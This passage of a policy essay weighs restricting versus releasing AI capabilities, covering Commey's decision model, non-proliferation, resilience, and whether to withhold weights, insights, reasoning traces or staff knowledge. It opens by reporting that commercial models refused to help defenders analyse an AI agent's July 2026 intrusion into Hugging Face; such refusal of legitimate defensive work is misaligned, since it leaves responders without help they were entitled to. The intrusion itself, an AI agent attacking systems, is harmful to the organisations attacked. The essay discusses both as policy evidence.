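Restrictions have hindered defenders in at least one documented case. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using commercial models through their APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

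One incident can't show how often this happens. It also isn't a clear argument for public release, because a developer could have given the team a private copy of a closed model in advance or offered an emergency mode to identified responders.

Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, early access comes out slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. When Commey varies 13 inputs over 2,048 combinations, immediate release with safeguards comes first in 44% of them, early access in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with few restrictions in 7%.

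These percentages reflect the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges, permanent control came first in 32% of cases instead of 18%. The result depended heavily on how much harm opportunists do. Permanent control came first in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for that harm, but in 38% in the highest. Nobody has measured that harm, or how long any of these groups take to get a substitute, so the model is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

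### Should governments try to keep dangerous capabilities scarce?

Advocates of non-proliferation want states to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as states try to do with nuclear weapons. The best reason to think this could help is that a restriction delays Commey's opportunists longest, because they could never train a model and have no substitute, even if it barely affects a rival state.

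The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects that nuclear non-proliferation has taken enormous effort, including international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was also somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that weights files and training methods lack.

Chips are the nearest equivalent. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that large computing facilities are easier to govern than algorithms or data because they are hard to hide and few companies supply them. But chips limit training much more than use. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. This limit on training also weakens over time. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost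 of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers". She explains in *Helen Toner*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that this buffer is the period between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at high cost, and its wide spread. A buffer of five years might be long enough to prepare. Some of this time passes even without restrictions, because few people can afford the capability at first. A restriction can lengthen the buffer to give defenders time to act, but it should end when the extra time is no longer useful.

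The obvious reply is that defenders may waste the time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that early access works, meaning that the defender finishes before both the public release and the adversary's substitute:

> chance of success = [d ÷ (d + s)] × [1 − e^(−(d + s) × length of early access)]

Here *d* is the rate at which defenders finish and *s* is the rate at which adversaries get substitutes, both per year. In Commey's baseline, defenders take just under five months on average, so *d* is 2.5, and *s* is 0.95. A year of early access then succeeds about 70% of the time. Extending it to two years adds only two percentage points, because by the end of the first year either the defender has usually finished or the adversary has a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance is about 11% however long the early access lasts. A government that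 wants to use a buffer would therefore often do better to pay for faster repairs than to lengthen the restriction.

Supporters of resilience go further and would put most of the effort into defences. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the marginal-risk procedure, took this position in 2025. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to departures from it, such as a phishing email or a malicious DNA design.

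Resilience works well against threats that defenders can counter easily, but poorly against a virus that has no vaccine or the kind of knowledge that Shevlane and Dafoe compare to a centrifuge design. Defences also take time to build, and restriction can provide some of that time. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, so the practical disagreement is often about how much of each to use.

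*The Closing Window* raises a different concern, that governments may later want to restrain AI development and find that they can't. It classes both the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Even deleting an unreleased model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many chips and a government has no reliable way to prove to a rival that it has destroyed them all.

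A developer can release next year what it withholds today, but can't do the opposite. That gives it a reason to wait if it might learn something in the meantime. Suppose it could spend three more months testing a model, with a 5% chance of finding a serious danger that would persuade it not to release. Waiting makes sense if:

> chance of finding the danger × harm avoided > months of waiting × benefit per month

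With these invented numbers, the harm avoided would have to outweigh 60 months of the model's benefits. A model that might help someone cause a pandemic could easily meet that condition, while a slightly better writing assistant would not. But if another developer releases an equally dangerous model during the three months, waiting avoids much less harm.

If this argument is applied more widely, it is hard to know when to stop. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return and recommends acting early for that reason. The same uncertainty will apply to later models, so a government that always waited for certainty would never allow a release. The measures proposed for now are milder, mostly tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, and people could keep using existing models.

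Control can also do lasting damage, for example if an adversary breaks into the one company that holds a capability, or a government takes it over for political ends. Commey's baseline sets the harm from such events at zero. Permanent control was the best option in about 26% of cases where the assumed harm was low and 13% where it was high.

### Weights, insights, traces and people

The criteria give quite different answers for four artefacts that can each save some recipient a lot of time.

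| Artefact | Recipients who gain most | How well a developer can contain it | Whether it can undo a release | Main cost of restricting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | People who could run the model but never train it | Fairly well until release | No | Small defenders and researchers lose access |
| A compact insight | Developers with chips and skilled staff | Poorly | No | Science slows, including the company's own |
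| Reasoning traces | Developers a few months behind, with a good base model | Fairly well, by hiding them | Partly, by hiding future traces | Users see less of how the model reached an answer |
| Staff knowledge | Developers without experience of large training runs | Poorly | No | Employees lose freedom, and colleagues share less |

The case for restriction is clearest for model weights when the capability is very dangerous and nobody can download an equivalent. The developer can guard the file fairly well but can't undo a mistaken release. The case is much weaker once a comparable open model exists, so a decision to withhold weights should come with a list of events that would reopen it. Commey suggests several, including new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, and chosen defenders failing to deploy the protections they promised.

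A compact insight can rank high, because a rival with plenty of chips could gain a great deal from it, but a company can do little to stop it from leaking. *The Closing Window* considers interviewing researchers regularly to check that they aren't doing prohibited work, but concedes that this would fail if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. A company can still delay publication without anyone's permission, which might gain it several months. It can reserve heavier precautions for the few insights that would most help a dangerous recipient.

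Reasoning traces rank lower for most recipients, but hiding them is easy and reversible, so a developer can do it without being sure that distillation is a serious threat. Rivals can switch to open reasoning models, though, so the developer should check from time to time whether hiding the traces still delays anyone.

Staff knowledge is the hardest of the four to restrict. It may save a builder more time than any document, but the most effective measures, such as stopping engineers from changing jobs or leaving the country, would be intolerable in most circumstances. A company can at least divide up its most sensitive work so that few employees know all of it. Governments may do better to control the chips that engineers would need to be useful to a rival.
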